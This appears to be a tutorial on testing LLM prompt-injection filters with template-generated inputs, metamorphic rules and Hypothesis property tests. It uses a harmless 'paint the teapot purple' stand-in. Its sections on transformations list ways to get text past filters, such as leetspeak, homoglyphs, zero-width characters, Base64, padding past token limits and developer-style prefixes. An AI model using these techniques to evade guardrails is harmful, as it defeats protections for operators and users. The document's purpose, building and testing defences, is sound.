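# Testing LLM Guardrails with Template-Based Fuzzing and Property-Based Tests in Continuous Integration

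## Prompt filters and automated software tests: the background

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Many companies now build products around one, such as customer-service chats and coding assistants, and much of the text that reaches the model comes from strangers. Developers place controls called guardrails around the model to keep hostile text away from it. One common guardrail is the prompt filter, which reads text bound for the model and decides whether to block it.

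A prompt filter is software, so a change to it can break it. Automated tests run many inputs through the filter after each change and compare its verdicts with the correct ones. The methods for doing this include fuzzing, property-based testing and continuous integration, which programmers have used for decades on compilers, text editors and web services.

### What the filter is there to stop

Prompt injection is text an attacker writes to replace the developer's instructions to the model with their own. In direct injection, the attacker types this text into the application. In indirect injection, the attacker hides it in a web page, a document or another program's output, which the application later fetches and passes to the model.

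A jailbreak disguises a request, for example as a story or a role-play, to get an answer that the model was trained to refuse. Jailbreaks and prompt injection overlap in practice, since attackers use role-play for both, and some filters target both.

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a benchmark for injection filters, describes the usual setup. The filter receives untrusted text as a single string and either blocks it or forwards it unchanged. It keeps no memory of earlier requests and never sees the model's reply. This makes the filter easy to test without running the language model behind it, because a test needs only a string and the expected verdict.

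Running the filter before the model also makes the filter's two possible mistakes unequal. The model may still refuse an attack that gets past the filter, but it never receives a legitimate request that the filter blocks, so no later step can correct that mistake.

### How filters decide

The oldest kind of filter is a list of keywords and regular expressions, which are patterns that can match many spellings of a phrase. Suppose, as a harmless stand-in for an attack, that a filter must block orders to "paint the teapot purple". A regular expression can match those words in upper or lower case, with any number of spaces between them. It will miss "give the teapot a purple coat", and it will block a customer who asks why somebody told her to paint the teapot purple. Shire and Kim built such a filter from four groups of patterns, blocking a prompt if any pattern matched, and used it as a lower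 bound for the other filters. Rules have the advantage that they always give the same result for the same prompt, and anyone can see which pattern matched.

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples instead. The simplest one in *PIDS-Bench* weighs single words and pairs of neighbouring words. The two larger ones, DistilBERT and DeBERTa, are neural networks that other groups trained on general text and that Shire and Kim then trained further on about 27,000 labelled prompts. Each classifier gives a prompt a score between 0 and 1, and the filter blocks prompts that score at or above a threshold.

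The threshold is chosen separately from the model. A prompt that scores 0.62 gets through at a threshold of 0.7 but is blocked at 0.5. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate requests. Shire and Kim tested thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.002 on prompts held out for this purpose and kept the one that worked best. They left third-party classifiers at 0.5.

The third kind of filter is a language model. The developer gives it the text and a description of what to block, and it returns a verdict. Llama Guard is a well-known family of such models. This kind of filter can recognise a meaning that no pattern covers, but it is usually slower and more expensive than a pattern match, and its verdict on the same text can vary if the model picks its words partly at random. Because it reads the hostile text, an attacker can also address it directly. The small version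 of Llama Guard that Shire and Kim tested gave them only a verdict, not a continuous score, so they had no threshold to adjust.

### Counting the mistakes

A missed attack (a false negative) is an input that the filter should block and lets through. Over-blocking (a false positive) is the blocking of a legitimate input. Take a made-up test of 1,000 inputs, 100 of them attacks:

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
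|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Legitimate inputs | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of attacks that the filter blocks, here 90/100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate inputs that it blocks, here 45/900, or 5%. A third measure, precision, is the share of blocked inputs that really were attacks: 90/135, or about 67%. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

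F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.667 × 0.9 / (0.667 + 0.9) ≈ 0.77

F1 is convenient for ranking filters, but it depends on the mix of inputs as well as on the filter. If the same filter, with the same recall and false-positive rate, is tested on 500 attacks and 500 legitimate inputs, it blocks 450 attacks and 25 legitimate inputs, and its F1 rises to 0.92.

Attacks are usually rare in live traffic. If one input in a thousand is an attack, a filter that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly blocks 5% of legitimate requests will stop 90 attacks and block 4,995 legitimate requests in every 100,000 inputs. For this reason Jacob and colleagues, whose work Shire and Kim cite, treat a very low false-positive rate as a primary requirement for any filter in real use.

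A high F1 score can also hide a specific weakness. One classifier in *PIDS-Bench* scored above 0.98 on ordinary test prompts, roughly half of them attacks, but blocked about a third of 872 legitimate prompts on security-related subjects. Shire and Kim drew these legitimate prompts from public collections and chose them to provoke over-blocking, so the result does not estimate the false-positive rate in ordinary use. No threshold let any of the classifiers they trained reach an F1 of 0.95 while keeping the false-positive rate on the security-related set at or below 10%. A test suite that reports only F1 on a mixed set of prompts would miss this weakness. It needs to report recall and the false-positive rate separately, and its legitimate inputs need to be chosen as carefully as its attacks.

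### Where the testing methods come from

Fuzzing is testing a program with large numbers of automatically generated inputs. It began in the autumn of 1988, when Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was working from home over a telephone line during a thunderstorm. Noise on the line added stray characters to his commands, and these crashed the programs that received them. He made the problem a class project, which *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989) describes. A small program named fuzz produced random characters, and scripts fed them to 88 standard utilities and checked for the file that UNIX leaves after a crash. On the six systems tested at length, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the utilities crashed or hung.

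Any such test needs an oracle, which is a way to decide whether the output is correct. Miller deliberately used a crude one, under which a program passed unless it crashed or hung. *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025), a textbook chapter he co-wrote, points out that a Java compiler could print the Gettysburg Address in Latin and still pass.

This is a serious limit for prompt filters, because in their worst failures, such as missing an attack, they still return a well-formed answer. To catch such a failure, the tester has to know the right verdict in advance, which is one reason to build inputs from templates (texts with empty slots that a program fills) instead of from random characters. Feedback-guided fuzzing also departs from Miller's method, by using earlier results to decide which inputs to generate next. AFL, a widely used fuzzer, alters existing inputs and keeps the altered versions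 that reach parts of the program no earlier input had reached.

A property-based test states a rule for all inputs of some kind and uses a library to search for an input that breaks it. Claessen and Hughes (2000) introduced the style with *QuickCheck*, a tool for the programming language Haskell. In their first example, the rule is that reversing a list twice gives back the original. The programmer writes this rule as a one-line function, and QuickCheck tries it on 100 random lists. They also test a false rule, that reversing two joined lists gives the first one reversed followed by the second one reversed. QuickCheck refutes it on the first attempt, with the lists [2] and [-2, 1]. A passing run can still consist mostly of very simple cases. In one of their sample runs, which tested the insertion of a number into a sorted list, all 100 cases passed, but only 19 of the lists had more than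 one element.

MacIver (2015), in *Hypothesis 1.0 is out*, announced Hypothesis, a Python library based on QuickCheck that reduces a failing input to a simple one before reporting it. MacIver's *In praise of property-based testing* (Increment, 2019) describes a bug that Hypothesis found in BinaryOrNot, a library that guesses whether a file holds text or binary data. The test required only that the function never crash, not that its guesses be right, and Hypothesis crashed it with a string a few bytes long. A prompt filter also sorts arbitrary strings into two classes, and a crash there can be a security hole because some applications fail open, meaning they let input through when the filter crashes, times out or is unreachable.

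The difficult part is choosing rules that the software should obey. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, had an AI agent write Hypothesis tests for 100 Python packages, and it produced 984 bug reports. They checked a sample of 50 by hand and judged 56% of them valid. In one valid report, the agent found that a function in NumPy, Python's main numerical library, sometimes returned negative numbers where only non-negative ones are possible. In one false alarm, it reported that a class with "Dict" in its name did not behave like a Python dictionary, which the maintainers had never intended it to do. Anyone writing rules for a filter runs the same risk, since a failed test may mean that the rule was wrong rather than the filter.

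Continuous integration (CI) is the practice of building and testing software automatically on every change. Before CI, programmers kept their changes separate for long periods and merged them near the end of a release, when conflicts were slow and difficult to resolve. Agile Alliance's timeline of CI lists it among the core practices of Extreme Programming, a software development method, in 1998, followed by an influential article by Martin Fowler in 2000 and CruiseControl, an early automation tool, in 2001. In *Continuous Integration*, Fowler (2006) recommends that each programmer merge at least once a day and that an automated build, including tests, verify every merge. Generated tests fit this routine well. Claessen and Hughes had already cited the ease of repeating tests after each modification as a reason to automate them.

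### Why a filter needs testing more than once

In software, a regression is a behaviour that worked before a change and fails after it. Prompt filters are prone to regressions because their verdicts depend on many things that can change, some without any edit to the filter.

The prompts change first, as attackers try new wordings and products that open to new groups of customers receive different kinds of legitimate text. Shire and Kim measured how filters perform when the subject changes. DistilBERT caught nearly all attacks in most fields but only 43.5% of those set in a programming context. The simple word-pair classifier kept its recall on legal text but blocked 25.2% of the legitimate legal prompts.

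A classifier's best threshold can change widely when it is retrained. Shire and Kim trained DeBERTa five times on the same data with the same settings, varying only the random seed. The best threshold was 0.01 in one run, 0.904 in another, and in between for the other three, while F1 on ordinary test prompts barely changed. A team that retrains its classifier and keeps the old threshold may therefore change the filter's behaviour considerably without changing any setting. The team would not see this in a headline score computed with a retuned threshold.

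Rules change whenever somebody adds a pattern to stop an attack that got through, and the new pattern may also match a phrase that ordinary customers use. A classifier also depends on third-party libraries to split text into tokens and run the network. Shire and Kim fixed the exact version of each library they used and published the list so that others could reproduce their results. But if an application team accepts routine updates, a change to the code that splits the text could alter the scores even when the model stays the same.

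Hosted models are the hardest case for CI. If a filter uses another company's language model as its judge, that company can replace or retune the model without changing its name. The filter's verdicts may then change even when no change to the team's code has triggered a test run, so the team also has to run the tests on a schedule.

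## Generating test inputs from templates

A tester can decide the correct verdict for a template once, then use a program to generate hundreds of inputs that share it. This is faster than writing inputs with known verdicts one at a time.

Suppose again that a filter must block orders to paint the teapot purple. A template might read "Before you answer, {ORDER}", and {ORDER} might be filled with "paint the teapot purple" or "give the teapot a purple coat". Every filled copy is an order to paint the teapot purple, so the filter should block all of them.

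### Templates in tests of language software

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a procedure and free tool for testing language software by its behaviour alone. One of its templates, "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}", produces sentences such as "I didn't love the food". A sentiment classifier should label all of these negative, but Google's commercial service got 76.4% of them wrong.

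Templates can isolate a weakness that ordinary test data doesn't reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues trained BERT, a neural network for text, on film reviews. It correctly classified 91.5% of the ordinary test sentences that contained a negation, but failed 84.8% of the time on sentences from a template that put the negation at the end, such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't."

A CheckList test can compare a model's output with a label, or compare its outputs before and after a change to the input. For example, swapping one city for another in a complaint to an airline should not change the predicted sentiment, and adding an insult should not make it more positive.

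Ribeiro and colleagues also measured how much the method helps testers. They gave 18 people two hours to test a program that detects duplicate questions. Six people worked unaided, six had a list of language abilities worth testing, and six had the list and the template tools:

| | Unaided | List only | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Bugs found per person, minor ones excluded | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

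Most of the increase in bugs found came with the list. The templates produced about forty times as many test cases but added less than one bug per person, a difference too small to confirm with six people per group. Having many cases helps little if the templates test the wrong things.

In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) applied the method to hate-speech detectors, which sort text into two classes much as prompt filters do. They chose what to test by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. They arrived at 29 tests, each with a single correct label. Their 460 templates produced 3,495 of the 3,901 test cases, and they wrote the other 406 by hand.

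HateCheck filled one template slot with the names of seven targeted groups in turn, so the researchers could compare a model's accuracy across groups on otherwise identical sentences. One BERT model correctly classified 34.9% of the sentences about women, against 69% to 74% for the other six groups.

### Building a suite

The tester starts with the templates, which should differ in situation as well as wording. For the teapot filter, one template could be a direct order, another an order inside an email that the user wants summarised, and a third an order in the middle of a product description.

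A person can list the fill-ins for a template, or a language model can suggest them. The CheckList tool hides a word in a sentence and uses a model to suggest candidates. For the gap in "I really ___ the flight", the model suggested "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", which the user then sorted by hand. Without the sorting, "regret" would have ended up in sentences labelled positive. Some fill-ins make no sense in some templates, so the program needs a list of combinations to skip.

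The program then applies transformations, which are programmed changes meant to preserve the meaning. If a transformation makes random choices, the program should fix the random seed so that rerunning a failing case produces the same input.

The tester attaches the expected verdict to the template, and each filled and transformed copy inherits it. People should still check the inherited verdicts. In HateCheck, five annotators labelled each case, and fewer than four agreed with the intended label on 22 cases. Röttger and colleagues removed all 173 cases from the templates that produced these 22. Removing only the 22 would have left some groups with fewer cases than others.

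The last step is to remove duplicates. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures by altering the picture, the wording of the question, or both. Only 384,069 of their 661,500 planned inputs per model were distinct. Some of their edits change each word with a set probability, so a short question can remain unchanged. Duplicates waste time and inflate the number of passes. Within a suite, the program should delete only exact copies, because a search for near-copies would also delete the tester's deliberate spelling and spacing variants.

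### Every combination or every pair

Suppose the teapot suite has 12 templates, 30 fill-ins and 8 transformations, one of which leaves the text unchanged. Using every combination gives 12 × 30 × 8 = 2,880 cases. A pattern-matching filter can check these quickly, but a language model that takes half a second per verdict needs 24 minutes.

Pairwise coverage reduces the number of test cases by requiring only that every pair of choices occur together in at least one case: each template with each fill-in, each template with each transformation, and each fill-in with each transformation. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes an application that had to run on 72 combinations of operating system, browser, network protocol, processor and database, ten of which are enough to cover every pair.

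The teapot suite needs at least 360 cases, because there are 12 × 30 = 360 pairs of template and fill-in and each case contains only one such pair. It turns out that 360 are also enough. Number the templates 1 to 12, the fill-ins 1 to 30 and the transformations 0 to 7, and give template i with fill-in j this transformation:

transformation = (i + j) mod 8

Here "mod 8" means the remainder after division by 8. For example, template 5 with fill-in 17 gets transformation 6, because 5 + 17 = 22, which leaves a remainder of 6. Each template gets all eight transformations across the 30 fill-ins, and each fill-in gets all eight across the 12 templates.

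| Pair | Number of pairs | Cases containing each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Template and fill-in | 360 | 1 |
| Template and transformation | 96 | 3 or 4 |
| Fill-in and transformation | 240 | 1 or 2 |

The smaller set leaves out 2,520 combinations. Suppose the filter misses "give the teapot a purple coat" only when the phrase is in a quoted email and the whole text is in a JSON wrapper. The 360 cases include that phrase in that email with only one of the eight transformations, so there is a one in eight chance that they include the failing combination.

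How often such failures occur depends on the software. In a NASA application that Kuhn and colleagues cite, a single value triggered 67% of the failures, and tests covering all pairs would have caught 93%. They warn that pairwise testing can miss 10% to 40% or more of bugs.

These figures come from conventional programs, where a faulty branch usually fails whenever its conditions hold, so one test containing the right pair exposes it. But a classifier's score depends on the whole text, so the one test containing a given pair may pass while other inputs with the same pair fail.

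Wan and Wang found this problem in the models they tested, which answer questions about pictures. They took questions that a model still answered correctly after each of 40 single changes, 20 to the picture and 20 to the wording. Then they tried all 400 combinations of one picture change with one wording change. For the two Qwen models, 26% to 29% of the questions failed at least one combination. Sets of 25 combinations that covered every pair found only 53% to 57% of these questions. Trying the strongest changes first found 65% to 68%, and an order based on other models' past failures found about 80%.

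The percentages may not carry over to filtering prompts, which is a different task from answering picture questions. But a team that keeps its old results can do the same thing with little extra work, by running the 360 cases and adding the combinations on which earlier versions of the filter failed. It should keep mild transformations as well as severe ones, because in the same experiment, 11% to 14% of the questions that passed all 25 of the strongest combinations failed on a milder one.

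A smaller drawback of the reduced set is that only 45 of its 360 cases are untransformed, so when a transformed case fails, the suite often has no plain version to compare it with. The program should rerun the failing text without the transformation to find out whether the transformation or the wording caused the failure.

### Families of transformation

**Spelling and character changes** include swapped or missing letters, extra spaces inside words, and leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits that resemble them. Homoglyph replacement uses letters from other alphabets that look the same, and zero-width insertion adds invisible characters. These changes break exact-word patterns and change how a classifier splits the text into tokens. Perspective, a moderation service from Google's Jigsaw unit, recognised 98.6% of the explicit expressions of hatred in HateCheck, but only 74.0% of hateful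 sentences with spaces inside words and 68.2% of those in leetspeak. The sentences differed between tests, so spelling may not explain the whole difference.

**Encoding** rewrites the text in another notation, such as Base64, which represents data with 64 ordinary characters. A language model may read the encoded text even if the filter cannot. The test therefore shows whether the application either decodes the text before filtering it or has a filter that recognises the encoding.

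**JSON wrapping** puts the text inside JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. Shire and Kim include it because tool output often reaches a model in this form. They also add a prefix that resembles a developer's instructions to some prompts, to see whether official-looking formatting misleads a filter.

**Padding** surrounds the text with other material, as when an attacker hides an instruction in a long web page. It also tests length limits. Shire and Kim's DistilBERT classifier reads at most 256 tokens, and their DeBERTa classifier reads at most 512. If an application cuts off longer text without warning, the classifier never receives an instruction past the limit.

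**Paraphrase** changes the wording but keeps the request, so it tests whether a filter has learned more than a set of phrases. Programs usually use a language model for this, which makes paraphrase the hardest of these changes to control.

**Translation** lets the templates test filters that serve users in several languages. Running the templates through a translator isn't enough, because a fill-in may need a different ending in each sentence and some tests have no equivalent in the new language. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the HateCheck suite to ten languages. It left out the tests of reclaimed slurs and of slurs with a second, innocent meaning because most of the languages had no direct counterparts, and it adapted the spelling tests to Arabic and Chinese script. Native-speaking experts wrote its 36,582 cases by hand, according to *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual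 and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023).

A tester can take transformations from ready-made collections, such as the probe library of the scanner garak, or derive them from what users do. *MTTM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023), a study of content moderation software, derives eleven transformations from real messages. Annotators read 2,000 messages in English and Chinese, judged 1,476 of them toxic, and found that the writers had deliberately disguised 121 of those. Each transformation had to keep the message's meaning, resemble what real users might write, and have a clear definition.

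Transformations can also be applied in sequence, but the order matters. Wrapping a misspelled sentence in JSON gives valid JSON, whereas misspelling the finished JSON may break its structure and so test something else.

### Matched legitimate inputs

A filter that blocks everything passes every test described so far. The suite therefore also needs legitimate inputs, which should resemble the attacks closely enough that a crude rule cannot separate the two.

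HateCheck has 11 tests made of harmless cases that contrast with hateful ones. Röttger and colleagues wrote each harmless case by changing a hateful one as little as possible, for example by negating it or by quoting it to condemn it. Perspective labelled 89.5% of the hateful cases correctly but only 48.2% of the harmless ones, and just 3.8% of the sentences that negate a hateful statement. SiftNinja, another commercial service, called nearly everything harmless, so it labelled 86.6% of the harmless cases correctly but only 9.0% of the hateful ones.

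HateCheck's imbalance is another reason to score the two classes separately. Of its final 3,728 cases, 2,563 are hateful, so a program that called every case hateful would be right 68.8% of the time. The two BERT models that Röttger and colleagues tested scored lower, at 63.2% and 60.2%.

The tester can build matched inputs for the teapot filter in two ways. The first puts the same 30 fill-ins into harmless templates, such as "My sister told me to {ORDER}. Is she joking?" This exposes a filter that reacts to the words wherever they occur. The second keeps the attack templates but puts harmless requests in the slot, as in "Before you answer, check the delivery date". This exposes a filter that blocks anything starting with "Before you answer".

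Legitimate inputs should go through the same transformations as the attacks. Shire and Kim did this for format changes, applying three of them to 333 attacks and 333 legitimate prompts. But their set of prompts with disguised characters contains 405 attacks and no legitimate text. A high score on that set could mean that a classifier recognizes disguised attacks, or that it blocks anything with strange characters, including text that customers paste from a badly scanned document.

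### Labels that a transformation makes wrong

The program copies the expected verdict from the original text to the transformed one without checking that it still applies. Sometimes it doesn't, because a paraphrase can turn an order into a remark and a spelling change can make a word unreadable. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 16 of 150 altered prompts did not keep the harmful intent of the original.

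If the same share of the 2,880 teapot attacks lost their meaning, about 307 would no longer be attacks. A perfect filter would let them through, but the suite would count them as missed attacks and report a recall of 89%. Tightening the filter to catch them would make it block harmless text. Older generators of test sentences may have done worse. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which 44% of the cases from leading methods had an altered meaning or broken grammar.

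A template can also turn a legitimate input into an attack. Shire and Kim's prefix, which imitates a developer's instructions, may turn a borderline question into something that a reasonable person would call an injection. They checked during construction that their format changes preserved the intent, but no independent annotators confirmed this. They advise the most caution with the results for this prefix.

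One remedy is to restrict the edits. Wan and Wang never altered negations, question words, words containing digits or words shorter than four letters, and their typing errors left the first and last letter of each word in place. Two annotators then checked 300 altered questions and found that all of them kept their meaning. However, a security test restricted this way can miss attacks, because an attacker can alter short words too. A tester who wants harsher edits has to check more of the results by hand.

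### Uniform wording

Text made from templates is more regular than what people write. HateCheck's cases average fewer than nine words, while a prompt filter may receive whole documents. Using a language model to vary the wording only partly helps. For two scarce types of attack, Shire and Kim had a model write three paraphrases of each original, and the paraphrases were still more alike than attacks from outside sources. These examples make up 38.7% of the attacks in their main test set, and every classifier they trained scored higher on them than on text from real sources. A suite should therefore report results for generated and real text separately.

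Another approach is to treat style as another variable. *ASTRAL* (2025), a method for testing the safety of language models, combines a category of harm with a writing style, such as slang or role-play, and a persuasion technique. It uses combinatorial testing, as described above, to choose a manageable subset. In the teapot suite, five writing styles would raise the full count to 14,400 cases. The minimum for pairwise coverage would stay at 360, because templates and fill-ins would still be the two largest lists.

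### Seed families and leakage

All test inputs derived from the same original text form a seed family. If a classifier is trained on one member and tested on another, it can get the answer right by memorizing the family. This overlap, called leakage, makes the score a poor measure of how the classifier will handle new attacks.

Splitting the cases at random almost guarantees that variants of the same prompt will appear in both the training and test data. Shire and Kim instead grouped each original prompt with all its paraphrases and disguised versions before the split, and kept each group together. For newly generated attacks, they also measured similarity to each training prompt on a scale from 0 to 1, based on shared sequences of characters, and filtered out near-copies at a threshold of 0.90.

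Template suites make the separation harder, because each case combines a template with a fill-in. Suppose a team trains its classifier on part of the teapot suite and tests it on another part. If it sets aside 3 of the 12 templates and 6 of the 30 fill-ins for testing, the test set has 3 × 6 × 8 = 144 cases and the training set has 9 × 24 × 8 = 1,728. The team has to leave the remaining 1,008 cases out of both sets, because they combine a training template with a test fill-in or a test template with a training fill-in.

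Even then, the same eight transformations appear in both the training and test data. Shire and Kim acknowledge that their training data already contained the same kinds of disguise as their disguised attacks, so the scores measure how the classifiers handle familiar disguises. Testing against a new one requires holding back a whole family of transformations from training.

Leakage can also occur later, when the team repairs the filter. Röttger and colleagues suggest that developers train on additional cases similar to those their model failed. This may well improve the filter, but once the team has trained it on a seed family, passing tests from that family no longer shows that it can handle new wording. The team can keep the old cases to check that the repair holds, but it needs new templates to test whether the filter generalizes.

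## Stating rules for a filter and searching for violations

A template suite works only for texts whose correct verdict somebody has decided in advance. A team may also want to test its filter on a year of customer messages or thousands of random strings, for which it has no list of correct verdicts. Testers call this the oracle problem. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, say it arises when the correct output is unknown, ambiguous or too expensive to obtain. All three can be true of a prompt filter. Nobody has read the customer messages, two careful readers may disagree about whether a question about the application's instructions is an attack, and few teams can afford to label every text by hand.

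### Comparing verdicts instead of labelling texts

A metamorphic relation is a rule that links the outputs for two or more related inputs. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, traces the idea to a 1998 report by T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu. His illustration is squaring: if x₁ = −x₂, then x₁² must equal x₂². A tester can check this for any number without knowing what its square should be. In general, a condition on the inputs implies a condition on the outputs:

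R_in(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), f(x₂))

For a filter, the input condition might be "x₂ is x₁ with extra spaces between the words" and the output condition "the two verdicts are the same".

The test program takes a source input, such as a customer's message, and makes a follow-up input by adding spaces to it. It then runs the filter on both and compares the verdicts. If the verdicts differ and the spaces didn't change the meaning, at least one verdict is wrong, even though nobody has labelled either text. With 20 spacing patterns, 1,000 unlabelled messages give 20,000 comparisons.

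Filters suit this method better than chatbots do because two filter verdicts are either equal or different. Terragni's group tested language models whose answers could agree despite different wording, so they needed a similarity score to compare them, and any error in the score became an error in the test. With a filter, the main remaining doubt is whether the change to the input preserved its meaning.

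The method can't detect a mistake that the filter makes on both inputs. Suppose a filter misses 10 of 100 attacks with their original spacing, and misses those 10 plus 5 more after the program adds spaces. The comparison reveals only the 5 additional misses, so a team still needs some labelled attacks, such as those from a template suite.

### A catalogue of rules

In the table, F(x) is the filter's verdict on text x, either "block" or "allow". C is the function that cleans text before the filter classifies it, t is a transformation that preserves meaning, and a plus sign joins texts.

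| Rule | Formal statement |
|---|---|
| Same verdict | F(t(x)) = F(x) for every text x |
| Still blocked | If F(x) = block, then F(p + x + s) = block for all harmless texts p and s |
| Stable cleaning | C(C(x)) = C(x) for every string x |
| Time limit | For every string x of at most N characters, F(x) returns a verdict within T milliseconds |
| Blocked in an outage | If the classifier gives no score for x, then F(x) = block |
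| Batch agreement | F([x₁, …, xₙ]) = [F(x₁), …, F(xₙ)] |
| Still allowed | F(t(x)) = allow for every x in a set of legitimate texts |

Not all of these are metamorphic relations. The time limit, for example, concerns a single run of the filter. But all of them fit the more general definition of a property-based test that Vikram, Sunshine and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?*, give: for every input x in some set, a property P(x, f(x)) holds. (A property can run the function again on a changed copy of x.)

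The **same verdict** rule fails when the change breaks an exact pattern match or moves a classifier's score across the threshold. With a threshold of 0.70, an attack that scores 0.71 gets through if the change lowers its score by 0.02.

The **still blocked** rule fails when the added text pushes an attack past a length limit, or when a classifier's score falls because most of the text is now harmless. The tester has to choose additions that don't change the attack's meaning. "My sister told me to" is harmless, but putting it before "paint the teapot purple" makes the sentence report an order instead of giving one. A complete paragraph about delivery times is a safer addition.

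**Stable cleaning** often fails because the cleaning steps are in the wrong order. Suppose a function deletes the word "teapot" and then deletes hyphens. Given "tea-pot", it finds no "teapot" to delete, then removes the hyphen and returns "teapot", which a second cleaning would delete. If the filter cleans a text once and the application cleans it again before sending it to the model, the model receives text that the filter never checked.

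**The time limit** catches crashes and endless loops as well as slow answers. Regular expressions are a common cause of delay. When a pattern nests one repetition inside another, the matching program may try a vast number of ways to divide a string before it reports no match. If each extra character doubles the work, 20 more characters multiply it by about a million. The rule needs a maximum input length because no filter can read a string of any length in a fixed time. Extra CODEOWNERS's *Why the security suite uses property tests*, which describes tests for a tool that handles GitHub code-ownership rules, gives a cap of 16,384 characters for one kind of generated text. Separate tests cover the application's larger limits.

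**Blocked in an outage** fails when an error handler lets the text through, perhaps to keep the service running during a fault. To test the rule, a developer replaces the classifier with a stand-in that times out, refuses the connection or returns nonsense. The test must check that the verdict is "block", because a filter that lets the text through would also pass a test that only looks for crashes. Extra CODEOWNERS likewise requires each of its tests to check the security result. Teams that choose to let text through during an outage, or "fail open", can state and test the opposite rule.

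**Batch agreement** matters when an application sends texts to the classifier in batches to save time. The code may drop an empty string and shift every later verdict by one place, or cut all the texts to the length of the shortest. Rounding can also differ between a single call and a batch, so a text might score 0.4999999 in one and 0.5000001 in the other. The test should therefore compare scores with a small tolerance before it compares verdicts.

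**Still allowed** fails when somebody adds a pattern that is too broad, or when a classifier treats unusual formatting as a sign of attack. It is the only rule in the table that needs labels, and a suite needs it because a filter that blocks everything satisfies all the other rules about verdicts. A filter that allows everything breaks only the outage rule, because it never blocks a text that could then get through.

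Vikram and colleagues describe a similar gap in a test of Python's sorting function. The test checks that the numbers in the output never decrease, but not that they are the numbers from the input, so a function that always returned an empty list would pass.

### How Hypothesis searches for a violation

To use the Python library Hypothesis, a developer writes a test function and describes its inputs with strategies. A strategy is an object that generates values of a given kind, such as integers between 1 and 5 or lists of strings. Developers can combine strategies to build whole prompts. According to Hypothesis' *Strategies Reference*, the basic text strategy draws from nearly the full range of Unicode, which makes it suitable for testing the time limit and stable cleaning.

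For the still-blocked rule, it is better to start from a text that the filter blocks and let the strategies choose what to add than to generate random text. The rule applies only to blocked texts, and random text will practically never contain the 23-character phrase "paint the teapot purple". A developer could tell Hypothesis to discard every text that the filter allows, but it would then discard almost everything. Hypothesis' *API Reference* describes a built-in warning for tests that reject too many inputs.

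Hypothesis runs the test on generated inputs until the test fails or reaches its limit, which is 100 inputs by default. The search is mostly random, but a developer can guide it by reporting a number for Hypothesis to increase. This number could be the running time for the time-limit rule, or the drop in a classifier's score for the still-blocked rule, which makes the test a form of feedback-guided fuzzing. According to the Hypothesis reference, guiding the search may waste time or lead it away from bugs, and the benefit usually becomes noticeable only above about 1,000 inputs.

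Once an input fails, Hypothesis looks for a simpler one that also fails, a process called shrinking. Simply deleting characters does not work in a test for missed attacks. Suppose the filter misses a malicious instruction because of its odd spacing. A program that keeps deleting characters while the filter still returns "allow" will end with an empty string, which the filter is right to allow.

*Test-Case Reduction via Test-Case Generation* (MacIver and Donaldson, 2020) explains how Hypothesis avoids this. Hypothesis records the random choices that produced the input, simplifies that record and generates a new input from it, so every simplified input is one that the strategies could have produced. If the strategies produce only orders to paint the teapot purple, shrinking also ends with such an order.

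Hypothesis' *Glossary* gives the record for the list [2, 42] as [True, 2, True, 42, False]. Each "True" means that another number follows, and "False" ends the list. If Hypothesis deletes the first two entries, the remaining record produces the list [42].

Hypothesis ranks shorter records first. If two records have the same length, it ranks first the one with the simpler value at the first place where they differ. For an integer, simpler usually means closer to zero. In a sample run in the API reference, the test fails for any list that contains a number other than zero. Hypothesis first finds [-1198601713, -67, 116, -29578], then reduces it to [-1198601713], [-128], [32] and finally [1].

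Each shrinking attempt runs the filter again, so a slow classifier can make shrinking take a long time. Since March 2026, Hypothesis has printed the random seed when shrinking takes more than five minutes, so the developer can reproduce the failure.

### A toy filter with two faults

This filter blocks orders to paint the teapot purple, but it reads only the first 40 characters of a text:

```python
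from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

PHRASE = "paint the teapot purple"    # 23 characters
LIMIT = 40

def blocks(text):
    return PHRASE in text[:LIMIT]

@given(dots=st.integers(0, 100), spaces=st.integers(1, 5))
def test_order_is_blocked(dots, spaces):
    order = PHRASE.replace(" ", " " * spaces)
    assert blocks("." * dots + order)
```

The filter blocks the plain phrase, and the test checks that it still does so after two harmless changes. Hypothesis varies the number of dots before the phrase and the number of spaces between its words. The `assert` line fails if the filter lets the changed phrase through.

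Suppose the first failure has 71 dots and 4 spaces. Shrinking could then proceed as follows:

| Dots | Spaces | Verdict | What Hypothesis does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 4 | Allow | Starts from this failure |
| 0 | 4 | Allow | Keeps it as a simpler failure |
| 0 | 1 | Block | Rejects it, because the test passes |
| 0 | 2 | Allow | Keeps it as the simplest failure |

The intermediate steps vary from run to run, but the final counterexample is `dots=0, spaces=2`, the phrase with double spaces. Hypothesis also tries other values for each argument and, if it finds none that passes, adds a comment to the report. Here the comment would be that the test fails with any number of dots, so the developer can look for the fault in the spacing.

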